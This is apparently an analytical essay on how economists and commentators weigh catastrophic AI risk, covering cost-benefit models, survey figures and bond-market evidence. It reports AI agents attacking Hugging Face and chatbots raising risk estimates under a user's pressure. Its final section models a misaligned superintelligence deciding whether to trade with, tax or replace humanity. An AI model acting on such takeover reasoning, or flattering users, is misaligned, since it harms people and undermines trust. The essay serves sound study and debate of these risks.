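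Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has blogged nearly every day since 2003. The sample includes an essay in which Cowen (2023) argues for pressing ahead with AI, and a November 2023 Bloomberg column, which Advisor Perspectives (2023) republished. Noah Smith, an economist with 441,000 newsletter subscribers, explained early in 2026 why he had become more worried, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. Soon afterwards he gave the podcaster Liron Shapira his estimate of the probability of doom, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* James Pethokoukis writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! Pethokoukis (2025) reviewed Growiec and Prettner's paper about AI doom in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, the day after the date on the paper.

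The other three texts are Jones's interview with Gilson, Leigh's lecture, and a November 2025 New York Times column about Jones's work on safety spending, which appeared in India in DT Next as *Future-proofing*.

| Text | Probability of catastrophe | Value of the loss | Comparison with the benefits | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen, essay | none, only "a distant possibility" | none | in words | none |
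| Cowen, Bloomberg column | none | none | in words | mentions a Stanford economist's study |
| Smith, post | none, but about 10% in the interview | none | none | none, but cites Jones in the interview |
| Pethokoukis, newsletter | other people's | the models' results | in words | Growiec and Prettner; Jones |
| New York Times column | none | none, only the spending that follows | none | Jones |
| Jones, interview | 1%, as an illustration | $10 million per life | none | his own |
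| Leigh, lecture | Ord's one in six, from all causes | VSL | in words, citing the models | Weitzman; Jones; Growiec and Prettner; others |

The table is a sample. It includes the last three texts because they use the economics of catastrophic risk, so its proportions do not show how common that is among commentators. It omits Alex Tabarrok, John Cochrane, Robin Hanson and Paul Krugman, who also write for large audiences, so it gives no information about their views. It also omits Daron Acemoglu, whose academic work with Todd Lensman models irreversible harm from new technology.

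Writers in the sample give estimates of what reducing the risk is worth when they report on an academic model, but not when they make their own case. Only Leigh mentions Weitzman. The words "tail risk" appear in Smith's post, but in a passage he quotes from GPT-5.2. Cowen mentions a study that weighs the risk against AI's productivity gains, presumably Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, and remarks that "You still end up pretty scared." He then rejects the way the question is framed.

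### Cowen's case from radical uncertainty

Cowen begins his essay by claiming that most living Americans have never experienced radical technological change, and that AI is about to end this calm. When printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea where they would lead. He thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI either, and that people who argue themselves into expecting extinction have acquired "an illusion of predictability". His own position is "radical agnosticism", which holds that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely.

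Cowen makes a sound point about long arguments when he complains of having to hear "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". Suppose an argument for extinction has nine steps, and each is 80% likely if the earlier ones hold. The conclusion is then only 13% likely (0.8 to the power of 9), although every step sounded convincing. Cowen adds that destruction is much easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together, so people who keep imagining the future from scratch will drift towards pessimism. If he is right, the people who know the arguments best may be more worried partly because they have rehearsed them so often.

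But 13% is not a small risk. Jones's planner with γ = 2 refuses the gamble on 10% growth at any risk above 4.9%, and the nine steps would need an average probability of about 71% each to bring the risk down to that level. Other routes to the same disaster may also add to the risk. Cowen doesn't multiply the probabilities, so a reader can't tell how far his scepticism lowers the risk.

The Bloomberg column is slightly more specific, describing AI as no more dangerous than many other existential risks, such as supervolcanoes, stray asteroids and nuclear war. But on the figures in earlier sections, a full-scale nuclear war, at about 5% a century, is some 350 times as likely as an asteroid strike that might end civilisation, at about 0.014%. Jones's planner could ignore a danger as unlikely as the asteroid strike, but not one as likely as nuclear war.

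### Alexander's reply

Cowen's essay first appeared on his blog, Marginal Revolution (MR), and the blogger Scott Alexander answered it in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as saying that nobody has any idea what will happen and concluding that it will be fine. Alexander tries three versions of Cowen's argument and admits that he has trouble finding a strong one.

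One argument is that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so we should assume that AI won't unless somebody shows otherwise. But the answer depends on what we compare AI with. If we treat it as one more major invention, there have been about a hundred and none has killed everyone. If we treat it as a more intelligent successor species, Alexander counts about a dozen cases since the australopithecines and says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time. Anyone who relies on the first comparison has to argue for it, and Cowen does not.

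Another version is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures and so has a chance of about 1%. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The crew might be scientists, missionaries, or traders in need of uranium. We could make the estimated chance that they kill us as small as we like by inventing more stories like these, so a low estimate reached this way is no reason to relax.

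Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant resembles the argument that extinction is unlikely because each detailed future is unlikely. That argument is wrong because the probabilities of the different routes to extinction add up. If there are 100 mutually exclusive routes and each has a 0.1% chance, the total is 10%.

The remaining version is that an unproven danger should count as zero. Alexander compares this with the early weeks of Covid, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, because nobody had yet studied whether it did.

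Alexander is right that ignorance about a risk doesn't show it is "distant", and right to ask Cowen for a number. He is less convincing when he says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. The starship's crew might have come mainly to kill us, to trade with us or to study us, and these can't each have a 50% chance. The rule fails for the same reason as counting scenarios, because the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Radical uncertainty is therefore no better reason for 50% than for 1%. Alexander's own estimate of extinction from AI is 33%, which he says comes from thinking about the question a lot, but he doesn't show in the post how he reached it.

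### If the world without AI is not safe either

Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander doesn't address and which doesn't depend on catastrophe being unlikely. When people ask whether he would board a plane that might not be able to land, Cowen replies that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so staying on the ground is not an option. If the United States waits, he expects China to create its own version of the same problem. He also thinks AI will help with other existential risks, and the Bloomberg column adds that AI is more likely to lower the total risk than to raise it.

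Neither text has numbers for this. The previous section compared the two worlds for an 8% risk from AI, using Jones's welfare figures for γ = 2 and assuming that AI would remove every danger except its own. The table repeats this comparison for other estimates of the risk and shows how dangerous a world without AI would have to be for building AI to be the better choice.

| Risk of extinction from AI | Risk that a world without AI would need |
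|---|---|
| 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of researchers | 0.1% |
| 10%, Smith's figure for collapse or extinction | 5.4% |
| 20%, Ord's figure if human-level AI arrives | 16% |
| 33%, Alexander's figure | 30% |

Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, with ten percentage points from AI and about 7% from everything else. Given that 7%, Cowen's argument favours building AI if its own risk is below about 11%, or about 8% if AI removes only half of the other dangers. This is a respectable case, and much stronger than agnosticism. Its weakness is that AI may add to the other dangers, since engineered pandemics make up almost half of Ord's non-AI risk and are what Smith most fears from AI.

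In the column Cowen also proposes to stop asking for the probability of doom and think at the margin. He says nobody is going to stop AI, so we should make it better and safer, and he has funded some alignment research. But cost-benefit analysis is best at answering marginal questions, because they concern what the next dollar achieves. Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending takes the development of AI as given and analyzes what additional spending achieves.

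Cowen's other complaint is that the pessimists have no large body of peer-reviewed research like the one that supports warnings about climate change. "In another context, this might be called pseudo-science," he writes. Economists have since produced several formal models of the danger, including Growiec and Prettner's, but these only partly answer his complaint. They take the probability of disaster as an input, or calculate it from steps whose probabilities are also assumed. They can show how much it would be worth giving up to avoid a given danger, but estimating the size of that danger still requires computer science and evidence about real systems.

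The comparison with climate research also supports his argument less than he suggests. Climate research explains how warming happens, and nothing equally solid explains how AI would kill everyone. But Weitzman could not get a reliable probability of 10°C warming from that research, and cost-benefit analysis of climate policy went ahead without one.

### What Cowen argues now

Cowen still wants to press ahead with AI, but he now relies on a forecast that it will change the economy slowly. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, argues that less productive sectors tend to take up a growing share of the economy. Many of these are governmental or subsidised, and he doesn't expect them to use AI quickly or well. In May 2026 he told a conference in New York that 40% to 50% of American GDP will be very slow to adjust, and that AI will raise growth from 2% to 2.5%. According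 to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, Cowen thinks the main problem is the strain of adjusting, especially for lawyers, consultants and others who will lose status. Lichtenberg's account doesn't mention catastrophe. In an undated interview that The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes, Cowen says he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world.

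Cowen's growth forecast is hard to reconcile with his 2023 essay, where he argued that nobody could predict even the medium-term effects of a radical technology. He now uses the forecast to argue that the federal debt will settle at a manageable level, which is a prediction about decades. If he can forecast growth from the structure of the economy, unpredictability is no longer a good reason for refusing to estimate the chance of disaster.

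Cowen's growth figure also lowers the risk that would be worth taking. In Jones's single-gamble model with γ = 2, growth of 2.5% instead of 2% raises welfare from 325 to 327.8, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction is about 0.8%. With logarithmic utility, the case in which Jones's planner accepts the most risk, it is 3.4%. Cowen also expects people to live much longer, which matters far more. If AI also halved mortality, the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise to 26%. His case for AI would therefore be stronger if it rested on medicine rather than growth.

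An attack on a virology lab doesn't have to wait for hospitals and universities to adopt AI. That weakens one reply he could make, that an AI which changes the economy slowly will also be less dangerous. Alexander doubts that AI will change the economy slowly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he says that the whole field of AI economics consists of smart experts shouting that diffusion is very hard. He points out that personal computers spread through most jobs in about 20 years, and that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way.

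### Smith's tenfold increase

In 2023 Smith argued that language models could not destroy humanity because all they could do was talk to people. He now says he missed the obvious point that computer code is also a language, so a system that learns to write it can act as well as talk.

He still expects very advanced AI to coexist peacefully with people, and he thinks an army of robots is a long way off. He is more worried that farm machinery will come to depend on software that AI wrote and no human can repair, though he expects people could use a rival AI to fix it. His greatest fear is that a terrorist will get an AI to design a hundred viruses, each ten times as contagious as Covid and fatal in 90% of cases, and hack into laboratories to produce them. He says he doesn't know whether this is possible.

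In the interview with Shapira, Smith puts the risk of extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10%. He had earlier put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and he says his figure for collapse might have been 1%, so the tenfold rise in the title applies to collapse. He refused to say how much of the 10% would be permanent, because he doesn't know whether survivors could rebuild.

Smith is unusually open about how he got the number. He asked several AI models, which started at about 1.5%, and "managed to badger them up to ten percent". He also looked at a 2023 study in which forecasters' answers clustered near zero and near 10%, and decided that society should act as if the second group were right. Neither method gives good evidence. A chatbot under pressure may raise its figure because the user wants it to. Choosing the higher cluster is cautious and close to the worst-case rule, though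 Smith leaves out the people who answer 90%. If the two clusters deserved equal weight, the combined risk would be 5%, almost exactly Jones's cutoff at γ = 2.

Smith doesn't value the loss, but his figures are enough to do so. If his 10% chance is of a plague that kills 90% of people, each person has a 9% chance of dying in it. With Jones's numbers for γ = 2, someone would give up about 35% of their consumption for the rest of their life to remove that risk. Smith ends his post by complaining that governments are not taking the danger nearly seriously enough.

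He does cite Jones, whom he says everyone should read, but for a different reason. Jones told him that he once expected the very good and very bad effects of AI to arrive together, and now expects the bad ones first. Smith has a similar idea, which he describes as a sequence of chatbot, genie and god. The genie is the dangerous stage because it has great power and does whatever its user tells it.

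### Pethokoukis reads the models

Pethokoukis reports Growiec and Prettner's results at some length. He writes that at a realistic degree of risk aversion, the acceptable risk of extinction is less than one in a hundred thousand, and that even people who cared much less about risk would give up over 90% of consumption to avoid the danger. He concludes that the paper amounts to an argument for ending the development of advanced AI.

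He objects that these conclusions depend on unprovable assumptions about risk and the value of the future, and that slightly different assumptions give different recommendations. He is right, and could have added that the tiny acceptable risk comes largely from how Growiec and Prettner scale utility. With γ = 2 and Jones's value for a year of life, the acceptable risk rises to 7.8%. The model then supports caution, but no longer supports stopping AI development almost regardless of the benefits lost.

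Pethokoukis also raises Cowen's objection that the model pays too little attention to dangers AI might help to solve. He quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls it a category error to think that AI will decide to kill people, because it is mathematics and code and doesn't want anything. Andreessen's argument doesn't answer the paper. Pethokoukis himself lists the paper's five ways in which AI could cause disaster, and none of them requires AI to want to kill people.

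Pethokoukis ends up fairly close to Jones. He thinks spending trillions on safety is out of the question, but that the paper supports spending somewhat more. He writes that "a federally funded moonshot on AI safety might be warranted", but doesn't say how large the moonshot should be.

### Jones's numbers in the press

Jones is the main source of the tools that reach a general audience, partly because he explains them himself. He told Gilson that he doesn't think disaster is nearly inevitable, but that a 1% probability is enough to justify large-scale spending. He described the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing. He also said that a few people had access to the red button during the Cold War and nobody pressed it, but he doubts this would hold if eight billion people had one.

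The New York Times column brought Jones's spending estimates to many more readers. According to DT Next, the software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated from grant databases that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. That is about 0.03% of the $300 billion a year that Jones says could be justified.

The column also claims that spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in "almost every scenario" Jones looked at, but it was justified in only 65% of his simulations. The column leaves out the value of a statistical life too, so readers learn that the answer is very large without learning why.

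Leigh explains the value of a statistical life (VSL) and compares advanced AI to a bridge that halves everyone's travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing with everyone on it. He mistakenly gives Jones's baseline as just above 8% of GDP, which is the average of the simulations. The baseline is nearly twice as high.

The investment newsletter Klement on Investing gives the baseline spending as 15.3% of GDP, which is about $13,000 a year for each American, and assumes that this would only halve the risk. It also says that a $10 million life insurance policy would cost $10,000 a year for someone with a 1% risk of dying over ten years. By that measure, halving the risk should be worth about $5,000 a year. The newsletter doesn't compare its spending and insurance figures, but the gap between them is consistent with the undercounting of costs in Jones's model.

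### After the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives, and a colleague put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Neither event seems to have changed the views of the commentators in the sample much.

In a March column listed in The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen argued that slowing AI was tempting but that America's enemies would not slow down. In August he wrote that when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much". The columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that by September Cowen was challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias replies that people who expect dangerous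 AI also expect powerful AI, so the investment advice they have given him is mostly bullish. He also criticises optimists for calling anyone with safety concerns a doomer and then wondering why these people don't behave as if the world were about to end.

Pethokoukis has not become more sympathetic to the forecasts. In July, in *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis 2026), he suggested that if one premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, the rest shouldn't be trusted, and said that the economic argument of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* was not great. If its growth rates are too high, that is a reason to doubt its timetable, but in Jones's trade-off slower growth also makes a given risk less worth taking. Later that summer, in Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis doubted that a deliberate slowdown would happen, even after the OpenAI attack and a letter signed by more than a thousand people in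 the industry. His reasons were mostly political, including polarisation and competition with China, and he didn't expect profit-seeking companies to slow down unless the government took the lead.

Smith had already said that incidents in which AI agents disobey lower his estimate of the danger, for two reasons. An agent that doesn't do exactly what it is told is less useful to a terrorist, and people don't act on a large danger until they have seen a small version of it. He gives the example of fertiliser, which American authorities began to watch closely only after Timothy McVeigh used it in a bomb.

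By this reasoning, the attack on Hugging Face should have been good news, as a warning. But the institutional response has been modest so far, since the White House accord that followed in September has no penalties. It also matters who notices the warning. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI did not know anything had happened until Hugging Face told it.

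## Do market prices show that the danger is small?

Cowen has another argument against the pessimists, which doesn't require anyone to foresee the effects of AI. If investors thought AI might soon end the world, prices would reflect it, and he sees no sign that they do. In his 2023 Bloomberg column, which the Bangkok Post (2023) also carried, he wrote that risk premiums were not especially high and that most economic variables were within normal ranges. Someone who expected doom could probably profit before it arrived by betting on volatility and against the stock market. Yet few seasoned traders were making that bet, and the pessimists he asked had almost never adjusted their own portfolios.

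In August 2026 Cowen made the challenge more specific. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts. A put is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays off only after a crash. Cowen thinks most of the bad scenarios include a stage of panic well before everyone dies, when buyers of the puts could sell them at a profit. He suspects that people who won't buy them sense, deep down, that AI won't be that bad.

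### Who would collect on the bet?

Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real risk that it kills everyone. Someone with that view has no reason to bet against the market, because the bet loses money if the economy booms and nobody can collect on it if everyone is dead. The bullish advice that Yglesias reports fits this view. It was to buy Nvidia shares, get a job at Anthropic for the stock, and buy out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay off if the market rises steeply. The shares and the job would both have made Yglesias money, and he did buy the shares. He finds it a little embarrassing that the worried view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

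Cowen refuses to count such purchases, because shares earn normal returns even if their owner is wrong about AI. That argument is fair for an index fund but less so for a concentrated bet. In August, Cowen reported that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, had lost $35 billion in two weeks.

His puts are a better test, but their value depends on how much AI adds to the ordinary risk of a crash. Suppose that ordinary risk is 3% a year, and that sellers charge 5 cents for every dollar the puts would pay. If someone thinks the risk of extinction is 1% a year, and that half of such disasters would start with a crash that leaves time to sell, they would put the total risk of a crash at 3.5% a year. Each 5 cents would then buy an average payout of 3.5 cents, so the puts would be a poor investment. At an extinction risk of 10% a year, the average payout would be 8 cents and the puts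 would be a bargain. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why people who don't buy puts may still believe in a moderate danger. The payout would also be worth less than ordinary money if it arrived a few months before the end of the world.

Professional investors have a similar problem. A fund that expects a 10% chance of extinction within ten years could bet against government bonds. If other investors come to agree, bond prices fall and the fund profits. If they never do, the fund doesn't profit, because either the government repays the bonds in full or everyone dies. The fund is therefore betting on when other investors will change their minds, and its clients may leave before that happens.

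### What interest rates should do

The real interest rate, the return on a safe loan after inflation, doesn't require anyone to collect on a disaster. It depends on how willing people are to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use the Ramsey formula from the discussion of discounting. With the hazard rate of extinction, δ, as a separate term, it becomes

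r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is impatience, γ is risk aversion and g is the growth of consumption. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who doubt that they will be alive. Borrowers then have to offer a higher rate. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

A bond that repays $100 in ten years is worth 10% less today if there is a 10% chance that nobody will be there to receive the money. That raises its yield by about one percentage point a year. The formula gives the same answer, because a 10% risk over ten years is a hazard rate of 1.05% a year. A 50% risk over the same period would add 6.9 points. Ord's 10% risk over a century would add a tenth of a point if it were spread evenly.

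The next table extends the calculation to other outcomes. In each row, there is a 10% chance of the outcome over the next ten years, and otherwise consumption grows by 2% a year.

| Outcome with a 10% chance | Change in ten-year yield, γ = 1 | Change in ten-year yield, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | +1.05 points | +1.05 points |
| Growth of 10% a year | +0.57 points | +0.83 points |
| Growth of 30% a year | +0.99 points | +1.05 points |
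| Consumption ends at half of today's level | −1.35 points | −4.03 points |

The prospect of extinction has almost the same effect on yields as the prospect of explosive growth, because an extra dollar is worth nothing to the dead and very little to people who are 20 times as rich. A high yield could therefore reflect either one. A low yield doesn't rule out either, because the risk of a collapse that people survive makes safe savings more valuable, which lowers yields. At γ = 2, a 2% chance that consumption halves would cancel the effect of a 10% chance of extinction.

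Share prices are no easier to interpret. If dividends grow at a steady rate forever, γ = 2 and impatience is 2%, then a rise in growth from 2% to 10% cuts share prices from 25 times dividends to about 8 times, because the higher interest rate more than offsets the larger future dividends. Chow and colleagues add that the company that builds transformative AI might not be publicly traded, or that a government might take it over.

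The growth part of the theory also has an exception that the extinction part does not. If AI keeps inventing goods that people badly want, an extra dollar will still be valuable to the rich, so fast growth need not raise interest rates.

### What real yields have done

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates with bonds whose payments rise with inflation, because their yields show the real rate directly. They compared these yields with professional forecasts of growth over ten years, and built a larger sample of up to 89 countries by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. Real rates were 0.2 to 1 points higher for each extra point of expected growth, and 0.53 points higher on average. At that average, growth of 30% instead of 2% would mean real rates about 15 points higher. But growth forecasts usually explained 10% or less of the movement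 in rates. In the 2023 version, a further test of cause and effect was still unfinished.

Their evidence on the risk of death is less direct. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These are risks to individuals. The paper also cites a few studies of saving and the fear of nuclear war, but they show only correlations.

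At the end of 2022 the ten-year real yield in the US was 1.6%. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) went further, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with human-level AI arriving within 20 years.

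Ten-year real yields mostly stayed between 1.5% and 2.5% in 2024 and 2025. The March 2026 interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026) covered, among other topics, why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates. Yields this low are strong evidence that investors as a group don't confidently expect either explosive growth or a 50% chance of extinction within a decade.

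Market prices are much weaker evidence against a 10% risk. The ten-year real yield was below −1% in March 2022 and then rose by more than 2.5 points in nine months, while inflation was high and central banks were raising rates. That rise is more than twice what a 10% chance of extinction would add. There is also no clear normal level to measure from. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and γ = 2, the formula gives 5% without any danger from AI, far above what investors earn.

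### Bond yields around new AI models

Looking at changes over a few weeks avoids some of this difficulty. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies American bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If better AI made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

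Andrews and Farboodi checked the result against randomly chosen dates. Allowing for the number of bonds tested, a change that large within 15 trading days either side of a release would happen by chance about 4% of the time. For 30 days either side the figure is 13%, which is too high to rule out chance. They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting site. Forecasters brought forward their expected date for general AI around the time of 17 releases and pushed it back around the time of 13. Yields fell mostly around the first group, a pattern that is less likely to be chance.

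In the simplest model, with γ = 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have to have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%. That is hard to believe when the whole ten-year real yield was 1.6% in late 2022.

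Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that repay on the same date would both be worthless if nobody survived, so a change in extinction risk alone should move their prices in the same proportion. Around the releases, long-dated ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, so something else must have changed too.

Economists have offered several explanations in which yields fall although AI is good for growth.

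- AI may enrich the owners of shares while the people who rely on safe bonds expect to earn less from work. In Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) excerpts, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe rate still falls to near zero.
- Ricardo Caballero argues that the gains go mainly to wealthy households, which save more of them and so push rates down.
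- Howard Kung and colleagues think faster growth would make the US government's debt safer. The cost of insuring that debt against default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

Share prices give the first two explanations little support. Both depend on gains for shareholders, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved as they did around random dates. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates matters further, reporting that yields fell around the release of models that companies kept closed but rose around the release of those that anyone could download.

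Theory doesn't even settle whether the prospect of AI should raise or lower interest rates. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, which raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. When the first version of the bond study appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) concluded that they did not. The study's July 2026 version concludes that investors may take the possibility seriously, because yields moved at all. I find the later reading more cautious, but it doesn't show whether investors expect AI to be dangerous.

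### Disasters that leave someone to collect

Finance has a well-developed way to price disasters that people survive. In 2006 the Harvard economist Robert Barro, building on work by Thomas Rietz, used it to explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. He estimated from the world wars, the Great Depression and other twentieth-century collapses that a country had a 1.5% to 2% chance each year of losing at least 15% of its output per person.

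Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that consumption and share prices both fall by 40%, while safe bonds keep their value. With γ = 3, an extra dollar is worth 4.6 times as much after the disaster as before. Investors will then hold shares only if they return about 3.7 percentage points a year more than bonds in normal years (2% × 40% × 4.6), even though the average loss is only 0.8% a year. If investors come to think such a disaster is more likely, that gap widens and the yield on safe bonds falls.

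The method works because bonds still pay after the disaster, and because there have been enough past disasters to estimate the odds. Neither condition holds for extinction. As Chow and colleagues point out, extinction would wipe out shareholders and bondholders alike, so it adds nothing to the gap between their returns, however likely it is. The ordinary risk premiums that Cowen cited in 2023 were therefore evidence about survivable disasters but not about extinction.

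Prices do respond to survivable AI disasters, even fictional ones. In February 2026 the firm Citrini Research published a scenario set in 2028 in which AI agents replace many office workers, unemployment passes 10% and a financial crisis follows. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market's fall that week may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. According to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026), Cowen dismissed the scenario as "incorrect right off the bat".

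The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved both kinds of danger. One study that Chow and colleagues cite found that share prices fell more for companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. Another, by Richard Burdekin and Pierre Siklos, used daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico and concluded that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war. But an investor who feared a war that would kill him had little to gain by selling, so steady prices are weak evidence that investors weren't afraid.

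## Why do commentators seldom use these tools on AI?

Commentators rarely say why they leave out a calculation, so readers have to infer the reasons from surveys, from the models economists use, and from how the same writers treat other dangers. Leaving out the tools is no oversight if a writer has good grounds for thinking the danger is close to zero, but it may be a serious one if the writer has never come across the tools or has readers who want something else.

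### The danger may seem too small to count

A writer who ignores the danger because it is improbable would have to put the probability far below even the 0.12% that the sceptical group of forecasters gave. An extra $1 billion for safety is worth spending if it lowers Americans' risk of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the money has to remove 1/340 of it, which good research might do. If the risk is one in a million, the money has to remove 29% of it, which would be hard.

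Surveys could show whether economists put the risk that low, but recent ones have mostly asked about other subjects. A Kent Clark Center poll of leading economists asked about growth over the next ten years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, about output, productivity, work and inequality in 2030 and 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, published under the same title, some economists raised existential risk in their written explanations. The survey also asked about six policies, including $120 billion a year of federal spending to speed up AI, but none of the six was spending to make AI safer.

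The Forecasting Research Institute does ask its expert panel about catastrophe, and 60 of the 277 experts who answered in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were economists. Its 2026 results on major risks give no separate figure for economists, but we can estimate one. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The 69 economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. If they share the panel's view of the danger at each rate of progress, their overall figure is about 0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 2%, or 3.1%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because this sum treats moderate progress as no more dangerous than slow progress. A person who lived through the whole period would then have at least a 0.3% chance of dying in such a disaster, and removing that risk would be worth about $31,000 to them.

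Economists may be less worried than the rest of the panel. "We Must Act Now", a statement that Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints in full, had nearly 2,000 signatures within days of its publication in July 2026, including those of the economists Tyler Cowen, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu. The signatories accept that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster. The only risk they name is large-scale job displacement. The organisers got such wide agreement by keeping the text short and vague, so its failure to mention deaths is weak evidence of what any signatory believes. But any signatories who ignore catastrophe cannot be doing so because they are sure that AI will stay too weak to cause one.

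The best reason not to use these tools would be that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. A writer who relies on this reason has to state and defend it, and no survey so far shows that economists believe it.

### A superintelligence may have no reason to kill people

A second economist's objection comes from Thompson (2026) of the University of Mississippi, who accepts that AI will become extremely powerful but doubts that it would use its power to destroy us. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, first posted in November 2025, criticizes models like Jones's for assuming the harm without considering what the AI would gain from it. Thompson assumes a misaligned superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips. To make them it needs zinc, which people own. Thompson asks whether it would trade for the zinc or steal it, and makes the people's position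 weaker step by step.

- If a government can punish theft, and punishing costs people less than putting up with it, the AI trades.
- If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move their production to a rival's territory. The AI takes only part of the zinc so that they stay.
- If a single AI rules everyone, people cannot leave, but they will produce little once they expect to lose everything. The AI taxes them instead, much as a secure dictator does.
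- If the AI has only one chance to take anything, people can produce just enough to live on. It cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet, so it has to pay in advance to get more.

The case of the single ruler carries most of the argument. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, s what it gets in each later year after people have given up, and T what it gets every year from a tax. If β is the weight it gives to next year's gains relative to this year's, it prefers the tax when

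β × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, s is 10 and T is 60. The AI then taxes people if β is at least 0.44, so it would leave them enough to keep working even if it valued next year slightly less than half as much as this year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient than this, since it can copy itself and has no natural lifespan. The AI's restraint depends on its patience, so Thompson also warns against deliberately short-sighted AI, which some safety researchers favour because it may be less inclined to seek power or resist being switched off.

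The result depends on the AI having no better use for the zinc, the land and the energy than leaving them with people. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that it could also clear people away and build machines in their place, spending 200 in the first year and earning 80 in every later year.

| Weight on next year (β) | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people | Best for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
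| 0.3 | 104 | 86 | −166 | take everything |
| 0.9 | 190 | 600 | 520 | tax people |
| 0.99 | 1,090 | 6,000 | 7,720 | replace people |

Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but here it protects them only up to a β of about 0.93. Above that, the AI chooses to replace them because it has so many years to enjoy the result that the benefit outweighs the loss.

Thompson argues in a footnote that the AI would still want human output. Even if it is better than people at making zinc, its computing power may be worth more on harder problems, so it gains by leaving the zinc to them. Economists call this comparative advantage. The principle shows that two parties who both exist can gain from trade, but not that what people produce is worth more than the resources needed to keep them alive. People need farmland, water and breathable air, which the AI might prefer to use for something else. A superintelligence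 could also build simple machines for simple jobs without giving up any of its own attention.

Thompson only briefly discusses an AI that does not need people. Such an AI would have little reason to steal from people, but its activities might still harm them, as a factory's pollution does. Thompson suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But if the AI needs nothing from people, it is unclear what they could offer it, however much they wanted to pay.

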